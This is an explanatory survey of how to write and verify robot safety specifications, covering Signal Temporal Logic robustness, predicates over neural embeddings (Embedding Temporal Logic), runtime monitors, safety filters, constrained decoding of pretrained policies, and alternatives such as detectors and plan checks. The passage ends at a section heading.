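# Safety predicates over learned representations in robotics: how to write them and how far they can be verified

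## Robot states, safety specifications and embeddings

A safety specification for a robot is a requirement on its behaviour, written precisely enough that a program can check whether one run meets it or a proof can establish that every run does. Engineers build specifications from predicates, which are conditions that are true or false at each moment of a run, such as "the speed is below 0.25 metres per second" or "the gripper is closed". Robotics adopted this technique from software engineering when controllers worked with a short list of measured quantities. Many current robots instead run on large neural networks that take camera images as input. These systems often contain no explicit number for the quantities a specification would mention, such as the distance to a person. Researchers have therefore begun to write predicates over embeddings, the vectors of numbers that the networks compute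 from the images. Understanding what such a predicate means, and what can be proved with it, requires a few concepts from logic, control theory and machine learning.

A robot arm carries an open bottle of water to a table where a person is sitting. It must never spill the water or touch the person's hand. The state of this system is the set of physical facts that determine what can happen next: the arm's joint angles and speeds, the bottle's position and tilt, the amount of water in it, and the hand's position. An observation is what the sensors deliver at one moment, here a camera image and the joint sensor readings. A state-based predicate is a test on the state, such as "the gripper is at least 0.5 m from the hand". This test is a stand-in for "the arm does not touch the hand", since a gap of 0.4 m hurts nobody but the half metre leaves the arm room to brake. Similarly, a 30-degree limit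 on the bottle's tilt stands in for "no spill", but it is a poor substitute when the bottle is full to the brim, because the water then spills at a smaller tilt.

### Always, eventually, until

Temporal logic uses a few operators to turn predicates, which describe one moment, into safety requirements for a whole run. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys their use in robotics. "Always p" requires p to be true now and at every later moment. "Eventually p" requires p to be true at some moment, now or later. "p until q" requires q to become true and p to be true at every moment before that. The arm's safety requirement is "always (distance to the hand at least 0.5 m)". An arm that never moves might satisfy this, so the engineer adds "eventually (the bottle stands on the table)". Adding "(gripper closed) until (the bottle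 stands on the table)" forbids dropping the bottle on the way.

Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, adapts these operators to real-valued signals. Each predicate compares a real-valued function of the state with a threshold, and each operator carries a time window, so a requirement can read "eventually, within 20 seconds". Besides true or false, STL can assign a formula a number, called its robustness, which measures by how much the run satisfies or violates it. For a single predicate of the form "f is at least c", *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) defines robustness as f minus c. Suppose the arm's distance to the hand over four steps is as follows, with the limit at 0.5 m.

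| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the hand (m) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Robustness of "distance at least 0.5 m" (m) | +0.40 | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

"Always" takes the smallest of the four numbers, because a single violation makes it false. The robustness is therefore −0.10, a violation by ten centimetres. "Eventually" takes the largest, +0.40. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) explains this rule by treating the temporal operators as "and" and "or" applied across time steps, where "and" is a minimum and "or" is a maximum. "Until" can give a different result on the same numbers. If the bottle reaches the table at step 2, then "distance at least 0.5 m until the bottle stands on the table" is true, because the distance requirement applies only to steps 0 and 1.

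The robustness value is useful because it measures tolerance to error. If the distance at step 2 had been 0.55 m, the robustness of "always" would have been +0.05, and no sensor error smaller than five centimetres could have changed the verdict. *Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (2023) counts a robustness of exactly zero as true, while other definitions leave it undecided. Joining the distance requirement to the tilt requirement with "and" means taking the smaller of −0.10 metres and, say, 12 degrees, which is meaningless without a common scale. For a predicate over embeddings, the margin is in units of embedding distance, and there is no general way to convert those into centimetres.

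### Encoders, policies and world models

Everything so far has assumed that the distance to the hand is given. The joint sensors measure the arm's posture, but the hand and the water appear only as pixels in the camera image. In *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism*, Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues (2025) consider it difficult, if not impossible, to devise a precise mathematical encoding of a physical object over pixels.

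Large networks instead offer an encoder, a network that turns an observation into an embedding. Two well-known encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, are pretrained on large image collections. Such an encoder cuts the image into small patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, computes a vector for each patch and combines the vectors into a representation of the whole image. After training, images of similar scenes tend to have nearby embeddings. Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues illustrated this with eight images from a simulated home, in which views of the fireplace and seating area formed one cluster and views of the dining area formed another. A small shift of viewpoint also increased the distance between embeddings. This is useful for a robot that navigates by images, but it causes problems for a predicate about a hand, because the camera can move while the hand stays still.

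A foundation-model policy is a robot controller built on such a pretrained network. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model, which *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes as a vision-language model adapted to output robot actions. At each step, the model takes in camera images, an instruction ("put the bottle on the table") and the robot's joint state, and it usually outputs a chunk of several future actions. The robot may carry out only the first part of a chunk before the model computes a new one. In OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, the language-model part processes vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and an action consists of seven numbers, according to *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026). The position of the hand may well influence the computation between the pixels and those seven numbers,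 but no variable in the program holds it.

A policy with good task scores still needs a safety specification. Kadam and Parsa report that OpenVLA and π0, another widely used policy, both succeed in more than 90% of trials on a standard simulated benchmark but drop to 0% in a variant that moves the objects slightly from their training positions. Small shifts are ordinary in a kitchen, where a bottle might be ten centimetres to the left of its usual place.

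A world model predicts what will happen, using an encoder that computes an embedding of the current image, called a latent state, and a transition model that predicts the next latent state from recent ones and an action. It often also has a decoder that turns latent states back into images, mainly for people to look at. Before the arm moves, a program can feed the transition model a candidate sequence of actions, step by step, and test the predicted latent states for a spill. Each prediction builds on the one before, so errors can accumulate. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that predicts video and actions together, counters this by replacing its predicted frames with real observations after each chunk of actions. A world model also has information that a single image lacks, such as whether the hand is approaching or withdrawing.

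### The representation map and its fibers

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from the physical world to the embedding as two functions. An observation function maps the state s to an image, and an encoder maps the image to an embedding z. Their composition is the representation map η, so z = η(s). A run of the robot through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on therefore produces a trace of embeddings z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. An embedding predicate is decided from the embedding alone, so it can depend on the state only through η.

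The map is many-to-one. Positions vary continuously, but a digital camera can produce only finitely many images, so some image must correspond to infinitely many states. Most of the lost information does not matter for safety, such as whether the hand is a hundredth of a millimetre further left. But the camera or the encoder can also lose a fact on which safety depends. If the bottle is opaque and tilted by 40 degrees, for example, it looks the same whether it is full or nearly empty, but it spills only if it is full. The encoder can lose further information, since it compresses the image and may drop a small detail such as a fingertip at the edge of the frame.

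A fiber of the map is the set of all states that share one embedding. For example, let x be the horizontal gap between gripper and hand and y the vertical gap, both in metres. Suppose an idealised ceiling camera and its encoder output only x, so that η(x, y) = x. The fiber of the embedding 0.3 then contains every state (0.3, y). The true distance between gripper and hand is √(x² + y²). At y = 0 it is 0.3 m, so the predicate "the distance is at least 0.5 m" is false. At y = 0.6 it is about 0.67 m, so the predicate is true. Because the two states have the same embedding, no function of the embedding can return the right answer for both, even with a better threshold, a larger classifier or more training data.

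A cautious predicate, "z is at least 0.5", is still available. The true distance is never smaller than x, so this predicate is true only in states that satisfy the real requirement, though it raises a false alarm at (0.3, 0.6). *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) defines failure on the same principle, counting a robot's information as unsafe whenever at least one failing physical state is consistent with it. How much this caution restricts the robot depends on the fibers. If a hand could always be hidden behind the bottle, every view of the bottle would count as unsafe and the arm would never move. It is then better to shrink the fibers. A second camera at table height supplies y, and a memory of earlier images may show how full the bottle was when somebody put it down.

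Grounding is the correspondence between an embedding predicate and the physical condition it should express. Kapoor and colleagues call its strict form semantic correspondence, which requires the specification over embeddings and the one over states to agree on every finite run. A condition on a single moment can meet this requirement only if it has the same truth value throughout each fiber. With the ceiling camera, this holds for conditions on horizontal gap but not for conditions on distance.

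### Three meanings of verification

"Verification" can mean three things in this field, each requiring something different of a predicate. The strongest is a proof, before deployment, that the controller in its environment satisfies the specification on every run from a given set of starting states. One method, reachability analysis, computes a set that contains every state the system could reach and checks that it does not overlap the unsafe states. Another looks for a certificate, a function of the state with a proof that a system starting on the safe side of the function's zero level never crosses to the other side. For the arm, the proof needs an explicit unsafe set (all states with the hand nearer than 0.5 m), a mathematical model of how the arm moves and some bound on how the hand moves. An embedding predicate gives only a set of embeddings, so the prover must also work out which physical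 states map to those embeddings.

The networks are another obstacle. Manganaris and colleagues find that many verification tools handle only simple networks of shallow or moderate depth, and that methods that propagate sets of states have succeeded mostly on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Falsification, the search for a counterexample, scales better, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

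Monitoring requires much less, because it concerns only the run in progress. Kapoor and colleagues define a monitor that computes the robustness of the run so far at every step and raises an alert when it turns negative. For the four distances in the table, a monitor for "always" would raise an alert at step 2 and keep it on, since no later step can undo the violation. The monitor doesn't need a model of the policy, but it does need a predicate that a computer can evaluate at every step from the robot's own sensors, fast enough for the alert to be useful. Because this alert comes only once the hand is already too close, some monitors add a predictive model and evaluate the specification on a forecast.

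A safety filter checks each proposed action and, if the action would lead to a violation, replaces or corrects it instead of only raising an alert. It combines a monitor, a fallback policy such as braking, and a rule for switching between the robot's normal policy and the fallback. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes this arrangement in general form. The filter does not intervene while a safe continuation remains, so the arm can reach freely for the table until its next movement would leave it too little distance to stop. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) builds such a filter directly from a temporal-logic formula. That filter intervenes when the proposed action would leave no future run with non-negative robustness, so the predicate must be meaningful for predicted states as well as current ones. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that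 a filter needs up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, which are hard to obtain when the hand is represented only by pixels.

The last kind of guarantee is statistical and bounds how often a predicate errs. For example, it might state that in at least 90% of new runs the predicate will detect every moment at which the hand is too close. Conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from held-out labelled data, gives such bounds without a model of the robot or the network. It requires a predicate with a numerical score, a set of runs in which someone has marked when the hand really was too close, and exchangeability, the assumption that swapping calibration runs with new ones would not change their joint distribution. The labels therefore still depend on the physical state, even if the robot never measures it during operation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*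 (2026) points out that the guarantee applies to the monitor's score and does not by itself prove the system safe when conditions change. Runs recorded with a clear glass bottle on a tidy table provide no bound for an opaque bottle on a crowded one.

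## Deciding whether a specification over explicit state will do

State-based predicates are easier to check, explain and reason about than embedding predicates, so an engineer needs a good reason to give them up. The usual reason is that temporal logic works with measured quantities while foundation-model policies work with images. This mismatch is an obstacle for only some safety requirements. There are also intermediate options, such as object detectors and checks of the robot's written plan, and several suit particular requirements better than either kind of predicate.

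### The mismatch between the logic and the policy

Temporal logic requires a labelling function, which Manganaris and colleagues define as a map from each state to the set of basic conditions that are true in it. If a robot measures its own speed, the labelling function for "the speed is below 0.25 metres per second" is a single comparison. For "the hand is near the gripper", someone has to build a function that takes pixels as input, and temporal logic doesn't specify how to build it.

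In the doctoral thesis proposal *Specification-Driven Planning for Safe Autonomy*, Kapoor (2025) objects that specifications over explicit state assume a robot always has access to variables that it often cannot observe. A navigating robot, for example, needs a sophisticated localisation and mapping system to work out its position from images. Kapoor also objects that designers must set every numeric bound by hand, and that small inaccuracies make the robot too cautious or too permissive. His example is a rescue robot that must find a victim while avoiding areas with fire. Even if the robot knows its own position exactly, nobody can give it the fire's coordinates in advance, because the fire's location is unknown and changes.

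The specification's vocabulary is a further difficulty. Kapoor and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on monitoring that a module trained to recognise a gripper "holding" an object may need an extension, or a second module beside it, once a specification mentions "dropping" the object. Each addition introduces its own errors and needs its own calibration. These additions are manageable for a factory robot with a fixed task, but a household robot takes instructions in ordinary language, so its engineers cannot list every relevant concept beforehand.

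Preventing a policy from violating a condition on the state also requires predicting how each action will change that state. A few lines of geometry are enough for a wheeled robot on a flat floor, but for water in a tilted bottle, an engineer rarely has a model that is both accurate and fast enough to run before every movement.

The argument predates foundation-model policies. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai et al., 2018) calls it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example "road strongly bends to the right", which is impractical to write as a constraint on pixel values.

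However, Seshia and colleagues also argued that the system around the network can usually have a precise specification. For an automatic emergency brake, they wrote "always (if the vehicle is moving, its distance to obstacles is greater than Δ)" in STL, where Δ is a chosen minimum distance. This formula requires only the obstacle's position, not a definition of what an obstacle looks like.

Writing a condition down is therefore a separate problem from evaluating it. In a simulator, a program has the exact position of every obstacle and can evaluate the braking rule on thousands of test runs, whatever network drives the car. On the road, the vehicle has only estimates of those positions. The mismatch is a much weaker objection to using state-based specifications for testing than to using them in monitors and safety filters. Research on embedding predicates also relies on having the true state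 during tests. Kapoor and colleagues evaluate monitors written in Embedding Temporal Logic, their logic over embeddings, by comparing them with monitors that apply state-based specifications to the true state. An engineer who switches to embeddings still has to specify, at least for the test scenes, which physical condition the predicate should express.

### Enforcing explicit-state rules on pretrained policies

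Many safety rules concern the robot's own body, which its sensors measure well. Joint sensors measure angles and speeds in the same way whether a hand-written program or a seven-billion-parameter network controls the robot. Force sensors measure contact. Geofences, which confine a robot to permitted areas, need only its position and a map. Two lines of work show that such rules can constrain a pretrained policy without retraining it.

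Kapoor adapts constrained decoding, a technique that forces language models to produce, for example, valid program code. The policies choose from a finite list of actions, such as "move ahead" and "rotate left". At each step, the network computes a score for every action, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Kapoor's decoder intervenes between these two steps. For each action, it predicts the robot's next state with a unicycle model, in which the robot moves along its heading and turns, and evaluates an STL formula on the run so far plus this prediction.

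The hard version of the method sets the logit of every violating action to minus infinity, so its probability becomes zero. The soft version computes the robustness r of each predicted run and adds β·exp(α·r) to the logit, where α and β are tuning constants. Suppose "move ahead" has logit 2 and robustness −0.1, while "rotate left" has logit 1 and robustness +0.3. Without intervention, the probability of moving ahead is about 73%. With α = 5 and β = 1, the soft version changes the logits to about 2.6 and 5.5, which lowers that probability to about 5%, compared with zero under the hard version.

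Kapoor tested both versions in simulated homes on three navigation policies, SPOC, FLaRe and PoliFormer, which follow instructions to look for objects, such as "find a mug". One rule required the robot to avoid randomly placed regions of one square metre, and the other required it to stay within a random subset of rooms. The baseline was a conventional filter that made the robot turn on the spot whenever the filter predicted a violation. Each cell below gives the percentage of runs that satisfied the rule, then the percentage that completed the task.

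| Rule and policy | Unconstrained | Conventional filter | Hard decoding | Soft decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid regions, SPOC | 72.0 / 82.5 | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 72.5 | 93.0 / 76.0 |
| Avoid regions, FLaRe | 75.5 / 82.0 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 81.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 |
| Avoid regions, PoliFormer | 77.0 / 82.5 | 100 / 75.5 | 100 / 78.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |
| Stay in rooms, SPOC | 78.0 / 81.5 | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 76.5 | 95.5 / 80.0 |
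| Stay in rooms, FLaRe | 68.0 / 81.0 | 100 / 66.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 80.0 / 71.5 |
| Stay in rooms, PoliFormer | 73.0 / 81.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 100 / 72.5 | 85.5 / 77.5 |

The unconstrained policies violated the rules in 22 to 32% of runs. Hard decoding eliminated these violations but lowered task success by 1 to 13.5 percentage points. It completed more tasks than the conventional filter in all six comparisons, but this advantage is less certain because the differences were only 0.5 to 5 points and each rate, based on 200 runs, has a sampling error of about three points. Soft decoding preserved more task success but left violations in up to a fifth of runs. That may be acceptable for a preference, such as keeping off a carpet, but not for a safety requirement, such as avoiding a stairwell.

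The 100% figures depend on the assumed motion model and on correct regions. The experimenters drew the regions as rectangles in known coordinates, so the robot never had to recognise one. The robot could also always turn on the spot, so predicting one step ahead was enough to keep it out of a forbidden rectangle. A vehicle at speed cannot do this and would have to predict its motion at least as far ahead as its braking distance.

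*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to rules that depend on the past, such as forbidding a region until the robot has visited another, or forbidding a return to a region after leaving it. It excludes requirements that something must eventually happen. "Reach the charger within 60 steps" shows the difficulty, because no single step violates this rule until the charger is already out of reach.

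Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, handle such deadlines with a second policy, designed only to satisfy the specification. For each action the robot might take, their program simulates that action followed by the second policy until the deadline. The action is admissible if the whole run, including both the past and the simulated future, has positive robustness. The program then sets the probabilities of inadmissible actions to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Of all distributions over the admissible actions, this one differs least from the original policy's as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference between distributions. If the policy gives "ahead" 0.5, "left" 0.3 and "right" 0.2, and "ahead" is inadmissible, the new probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

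The method comes with a proof that at least one action is admissible at every step until the deadline, provided the second policy can satisfy the specification from the starting state. Under that condition, the first step has an admissible action. Every admissible action leads to a state from which the second policy can still succeed, so the next step has one too. The proof assumes that the robot moves exactly as the model predicts. If the robot slips and no admissible action remains, the program hands control to the second policy and the guarantee no longer applies.

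In simulation, Yüksel and Aksaray required the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps and avoid two others while looking for a laptop. In every configuration with a modified policy, all 200 runs satisfied the specification. None of the unmodified policies' runs did, but those policies had no information about the regions. Task success depended on how the second policy was trained. SPOC's success fell from 81.5% to 71.5% with one training method and to 59.0% with another, while FLaRe's fell from 100% to 99.0% and 95.5%, respectively. A plausible explanation, according to Yüksel and Aksaray, is that a second policy that can rescue the robot from fewer situations leaves fewer admissible actions.

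This guarantee covers a static home with a known floor plan and known regions, so it would not extend to a moving hand. One of the test specifications also requires the robot to monitor the stove before it docks at the charger, which sounds like a perceptual condition. Yüksel and Aksaray define monitoring as standing at the kitchen counter and facing the stove. This predicate is easy to compute, but it would remain true if an open cupboard door blocked the robot's view.

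Both methods need a probability for each action in a finite list, which policies that generate continuous motions do not provide. Diffusion and flow-matching policies are two common policies of this kind, and *Logic-VLA* (August 2026) cites papers from the preceding two months that apply temporal logic or related symbolic constraints to them.

### Detectors and perception logics

If a rule concerns an object outside the robot, an object detector may supply the missing state. A detector marks each object it recognises with a box and a class name, such as "hand". With a depth camera, the system can also estimate the object's position and use it to compute whether the gripper is at least 0.5 m from the hand.

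Ordinary STL handles detector output badly because a formula refers to a fixed list of signals, while the number of detected objects changes between images. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (Hekmatnejad et al., 2024) lets a formula range over the detected objects ("for every hand in view") and set conditions on their positions in two or three dimensions.

An engineer can audit such a predicate by replaying a run and looking at the boxes, and can separately measure how often the detector misses a hand and how far off its position estimates are. A missed object causes the most dangerous failure. If the detector misses the only hand in view, "every detected hand is at least 0.5 m away" is true because there are no detected hands to violate it. A careful specification therefore includes a rule for objects that disappear, such as treating a hand last seen in the middle of the image as present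 until the camera has a clear view of that spot.

### Scene graphs

Some rules concern relations between objects more than positions. A scene graph has a node for each object and a labelled link for each relation, such as "car A is in lane 2". Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues found in *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025) that existing languages over scene graphs could not express many traffic rules that involve time. For example, when two vehicles reach an intersection together, the one on the left must yield. To check this, a monitor must keep track of which vehicle is which for several seconds. The paper's language adds symbolic names that persist over time. It can express 110 of the 114 driving properties analysed (96%), compared with 87 (76%) for earlier approaches. In 30 test runs of three autonomous driving systems, monitors built from it recorded more than 40 violations, including 34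 failures to yield at intersections.

The 96% figure measures what the language can express, not how often a graph computed from camera images is correct. If the tracker swaps two cars, the monitor flags the wrong one. Still, an auditor can inspect the graph at the moment of an alert to see which link triggered it. The approach suits driving particularly well because traffic law already supplies a fairly stable list of objects and relations, while kitchens have no comparable code.

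### Checking the plan

Many household robots use a language model to write a plan in words or symbols before they move, and a program can check this plan against temporal logic formulas. Wu, Xiong and colleagues constrain a planner this way in *SELP* (2025). They have a language model translate the user's command into several formulas, then group the logically equivalent ones and keep the largest group. This vote removes occasional translation errors, but not a misreading that most of the translations share.

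*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang et al., 2026) tests a robot's language model at three levels. It compares the model's translation of a safety rule with a reference formula, checks the model's plan against the rule, and then executes the plan in a simulator and checks the resulting runs. One rule states that an oven must eventually be turned off after it has been turned on. The plan is enough to check this rule, because it either contains the step "turn off the oven" or does not. Another rule forbids paper towels near a hot oven, which can't be checked from the plan because "put the paper towel on the counter" doesn't specify where on the counter.

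The results suggest that a plan check can miss many unsafe runs. DeepSeek-V3.1, a language model from 2025, produced safe plans in 96.5% of cases, but only 34.9% of its simulated runs were safe. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 91.2% and 26.9%. The plans and runs were tested with different simulators and test sets, so problems during execution may not account for the whole difference. But Zhan and colleagues trace many failures to details absent from the plans, such as the exact coordinates that the model passed to the motion controller, and to controllers without safety mechanisms.

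A plan check is the easiest option to audit, since the plan and the formula are both short texts and a failed check shows which step broke the rule. But it assumes that the plan describes the world correctly. The simulated runs provide more evidence but no proof. Zhan and colleagues merge them into a tree and check rules "on all paths", which covers only the paths they sampled, and they state that the results do not guarantee safety in the real world. Vision-language-action models that go directly from images to movements may produce no plan to check.

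### Asking a vision-language model

The most flexible option is to give a vision-language model the current image and a question, such as "Is there liquid on the floor?" The question can use any concept people can put into words, and changing the specification takes a minute. Several benchmarks for household robots use such models to judge plans or runs. Zhan and colleagues consider these judges useful for preliminary screening but object that they lack a rigorous definition of safety.

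The experiments offer some evidence that images help. GPT-5 controlled a simulated robot safely in 67.8% of runs when it received images, compared with 53.6% when it received a symbolic description of the scene. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.1% and 30.7%. However, the models were choosing actions rather than judging their safety, and a run may count as safe only because the robot did little. For example, Gemma-3-27B had the highest safety rate, 77.3%, but completed its task in only 30.5% of runs.

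An auditor can read the question, the answer and any explanation the model gives, but cannot confirm that the explanation describes what produced the answer. The answer may change with the wording of the question, and a large model may not respond before the robot reaches the spill. A model used as a judge may also fail on the same inputs as the policy if both were built from similar pretrained networks.

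### Do embeddings remove the perception module?

One argument for embedding predicates is that they avoid all these extra components. Kapoor argues that pretrained embeddings provide high-quality representations without additional training, so a designer could add a concept by supplying an image or a piece of text. One encoder can serve many predicates, and nobody has to draw boxes on thousands of images of spills to train a detector.

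The encoder is itself a perception module, so the predicate built on it can make the same mistakes as a detector. A detector may miss a puddle of clear water on a pale floor, and the predicate will miss it too if the scene's embedding lies closer to that of a dry floor than to that of the reference spill. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that distance between embeddings may not match the logical distinctions a monitor has to make, and that different reference images can produce meaningfully different predicates. Each new concept also needs labelled examples to set its threshold. If this takes as many examples as training a small classifier, the predicate saves little work.

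Embeddings also make perception errors harder to allow for and diagnose. If tests establish that a detector's distance estimate is never wrong by more than 8 cm, an engineer can guarantee a true distance of at least 0.5 m by requiring a measured distance of at least 0.58 m. An embedding distance isn't in centimetres, so the engineer can't add a margin this way. When the detector fails, a recording shows a missing or misplaced box, but an embedding predicate leaves only a number on the wrong side of a threshold.

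Neither a detector nor an embedding predicate can find a hand hidden behind the bottle. A detector trained on a fixed list of classes cannot recognise a condition outside that list, such as "the worktop looks too cluttered to put down a hot pan". Embedding predicates are most attractive for conditions like this, which people recognise easily but cannot reduce to a few measurements, and which come up too often or too quickly to ask a large model about them.

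### Matching the predicate to the requirement

A specification can combine different kinds of predicate. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue for layered, context-aware guardrails because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions. In a layered design, limits on speed and force can apply whatever a perceptual predicate outputs, so a robot that fails to recognise a hand still touches it with limited speed and force. For each requirement, an engineer can start with the most direct measurement available and move to a less auditable predicate only if that measurement does not capture the requirement.

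| Requirement | Suitable predicate | Reason | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint speed and contact force stay below fixed limits | State-based | The robot's own sensors measure both | Sensor fault, or contact at a point without a sensor |
| The robot stays in permitted rooms | State-based, over position and a map | The boundary has known coordinates | Localisation error or an outdated map |
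| The robot reaches its charger within 60 steps | State-based, with a prediction up to the deadline | The route and the robot's motion are predictable | Slipping wheels or a blocked route |
| The gripper stays 0.5 m from every hand | State-based, with a hand detector supplying the position | The limit is in metres and hands are a standard class | The detector misses a hand |
| A car yields to the vehicle with right of way | Scene graph with identities that persist over time | The rule concerns relations between particular vehicles | The tracker confuses two vehicles |
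| The oven is off at the end of the task | Plan check, confirmed by the oven's own status signal | The rule concerns a named step and a switch | The plan includes the step but the robot fails to carry it out |
| The robot does not drive through a spill | Embedding predicate | Spills have no fixed shape, size or place | Clear liquid, reflections or a changed floor |
| The robot follows a new household rule, such as "don't disturb anyone who is resting" | Vision-language model | The rule is new and depends on context | Slow answers that vary with the wording |

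## Writing a safety predicate over embeddings

To express "the robot does not drive through a spill" as an embedding predicate, an engineer needs at least one picture of a spill and a rule for deciding when a camera image is too similar to it. Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) gives that rule a fixed form. Kapoor and colleagues' 2026 paper on monitoring defines an embedding predicate by five components: a set of target embeddings, a distance function, an aggregation operator, a threshold and a comparison sign.

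A program first computes the distance d(z, g) from the current embedding z to each target g. The aggregation operator, typically the minimum or the maximum, reduces these distances to a single number, δ(z). The predicate is true if δ(z) has the chosen relation (≤, <, ≥ or >) to the threshold ε. Suppose the target set contains three photographs of spills, and the current view is at distances 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 from them. If the operator is the minimum and ε is 0.4, then δ(z) is 0.5, so the predicate "δ(z) > 0.4" is true and the robot may drive on. The value of ε comes from labelled recordings, but the engineer has to choose the target set, distance function, aggregation operator, relation and encoder.

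### Formulas over a trace of embeddings

ETL combines predicates with three basic operators: "not", "and" and "until". "Eventually p" is an abbreviation for "true until p", and "always p" for "not eventually not p". These operators mean the same as in ordinary temporal logic, but they apply to the trace of embeddings instead of the sequence of states. Unlike the operators of Signal Temporal Logic, they have no time windows. Kapoor and colleagues' 2025 paper, which first proposed ETL, gives three typical patterns.

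| Pattern | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid | eventually (d(z, g) ≤ ε) and, for every hazard image aᵢ, always (d(z, aᵢ) > εᵢ) | Find the victim and stay away from fire |
| Sequence | eventually (d(z, g₁) ≤ ε₁ and eventually (d(z, g₂) ≤ ε₂)) | Visit the kitchen, then the hall |
| Stability | eventually always (d(z, g) ≤ ε) | Reach a viewpoint and hold it |

Small details can change what these formulas require. The paper's list of test specifications gives the avoidance formula as "d(z, aᵢ) + εᵢ > 0", where the plus sign is presumably a misprint for a minus. As printed, the formula is true on every run if the threshold is positive, because a distance is never negative. In the sequence formula, "eventually" includes the present moment, so a single image close to both targets satisfies it. If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, the engineer can prevent this by making ε₁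 + ε₂ smaller than the distance between the two targets.

The stability formula requires the embedding to stay close to the target from some step until the end of the run. In a finite run, that step can be the last one, so a drone that drifts for a minute and happens to face the right way in the final frame passes. A usable version needs an explicit duration, such as "close to the target throughout the last 20 steps".

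Robustness follows the rules of Signal Temporal Logic. The predicate δ(z) ≤ ε has robustness ε − δ(z), the predicate δ(z) ≥ ε has robustness δ(z) − ε, and "not" reverses the sign. A monitor that raises an alert when robustness is negative is poorly suited to goals. For example, "eventually reach the charger" has negative robustness from the first step until the robot arrives, so the alert only means that the robot has not arrived yet.

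### Four frames of a grasp

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a robot arm that closes its gripper on an object. They use target images of the object not grasped, L2 distance (the straight-line distance between two vectors), the minimum as the aggregation and a threshold of 0.409. The specification "always (δ(z) ≤ 0.409)" therefore requires the object to remain ungrasped.

| Step | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
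|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest target | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| Robustness of the predicate | +0.082 | +0.035 | +0.006 | −0.018 |
| Predicate | true | true | true | false |

The robustness of "always" is the smallest of the four values, −0.018, so the run violates the specification at step 15, the frame in which the gripper holds the object. (The paper prints −0.019, probably because it used unrounded distances.) The verdict is right, but the distances don't jump at the grasp. They rise by 0.047, then 0.029, then 0.024, and the last and smallest rise crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 0.43, the monitor would have missed the grasp in these frames.

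The example also shows a risk in negation. At step 15 the monitor reports "grasped" only because the image no longer resembles the pictures of an ungrasped object. An arm blocking the camera could have the same effect. This error is dangerous in an avoidance predicate, because "far from every spill" is true when the lens is covered. An engineer can guard against this by adding a predicate that requires the view to be close to at least one image from normal operation.

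### What else is in the reference picture

A photograph of a spill also captures the floor, the lighting and the camera height, and the encoder combines all of this into one embedding. The engineer wants to detect only the liquid, but the distance between embeddings also depends on the rest of the scene. Suppose an idealised encoder outputs two numbers, the first for liquid (0 for dry, 1 for a spill) and the second for the floor's colour (0 for pale, 1 for dark). The reference picture shows a spill on a pale floor, so its embedding is (1, 0). A spill on a dark floor has the embedding (1, 1), at distance 1 from the reference. A dry pale floor has the embedding (0, 0), also at distance 1. Any distance threshold that detects the spill on the dark floor therefore also raises an alert on the dry pale floor.

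Adding a picture of a spill on a dark floor solves the problem in this example. If the predicate uses the minimum distance to the reference pictures, a spill on a mid-grey floor, (1, 0.5), is at distance 0.5, while every dry floor is at distance 1 or more. A threshold between 0.5 and 1 then separates spills from dry floors. The extra picture helps because it varies the floor's brightness, which the engineer wants the predicate to ignore, whereas ten more photographs of the same pale floor would have changed almost nothing.

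When a predicate compares the view with several pictures, the aggregation operator determines how the distances combine. In an avoidance predicate, "minimum > ε" requires the view to be far from every hazard picture, while "maximum > ε" requires it to be far from only one. If ε is 0.4 and the view is at distance 0.2 from a picture of a spill and 0.7 from a picture of broken glass, the minimum version correctly raises an alert and the maximum version does not. For a goal, "minimum ≤ ε" accepts a view close to any of the pictures, and "maximum ≤ ε" requires it to be close to all of them. The maximum version suits several near-identical pictures of one goal, but it can never be true if the embeddings of two pictures are more than 2ε apart, because by the triangle inequality no embedding is within ε of both.

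The 2025 reach-avoid formula instead has a separate threshold for each hazard picture. It is equivalent to the minimum version when all the thresholds are equal. Setting them separately lets the robot react at a lower similarity to fire than to a puddle, but each threshold then needs its own labelled data.

### Learning which similarities count

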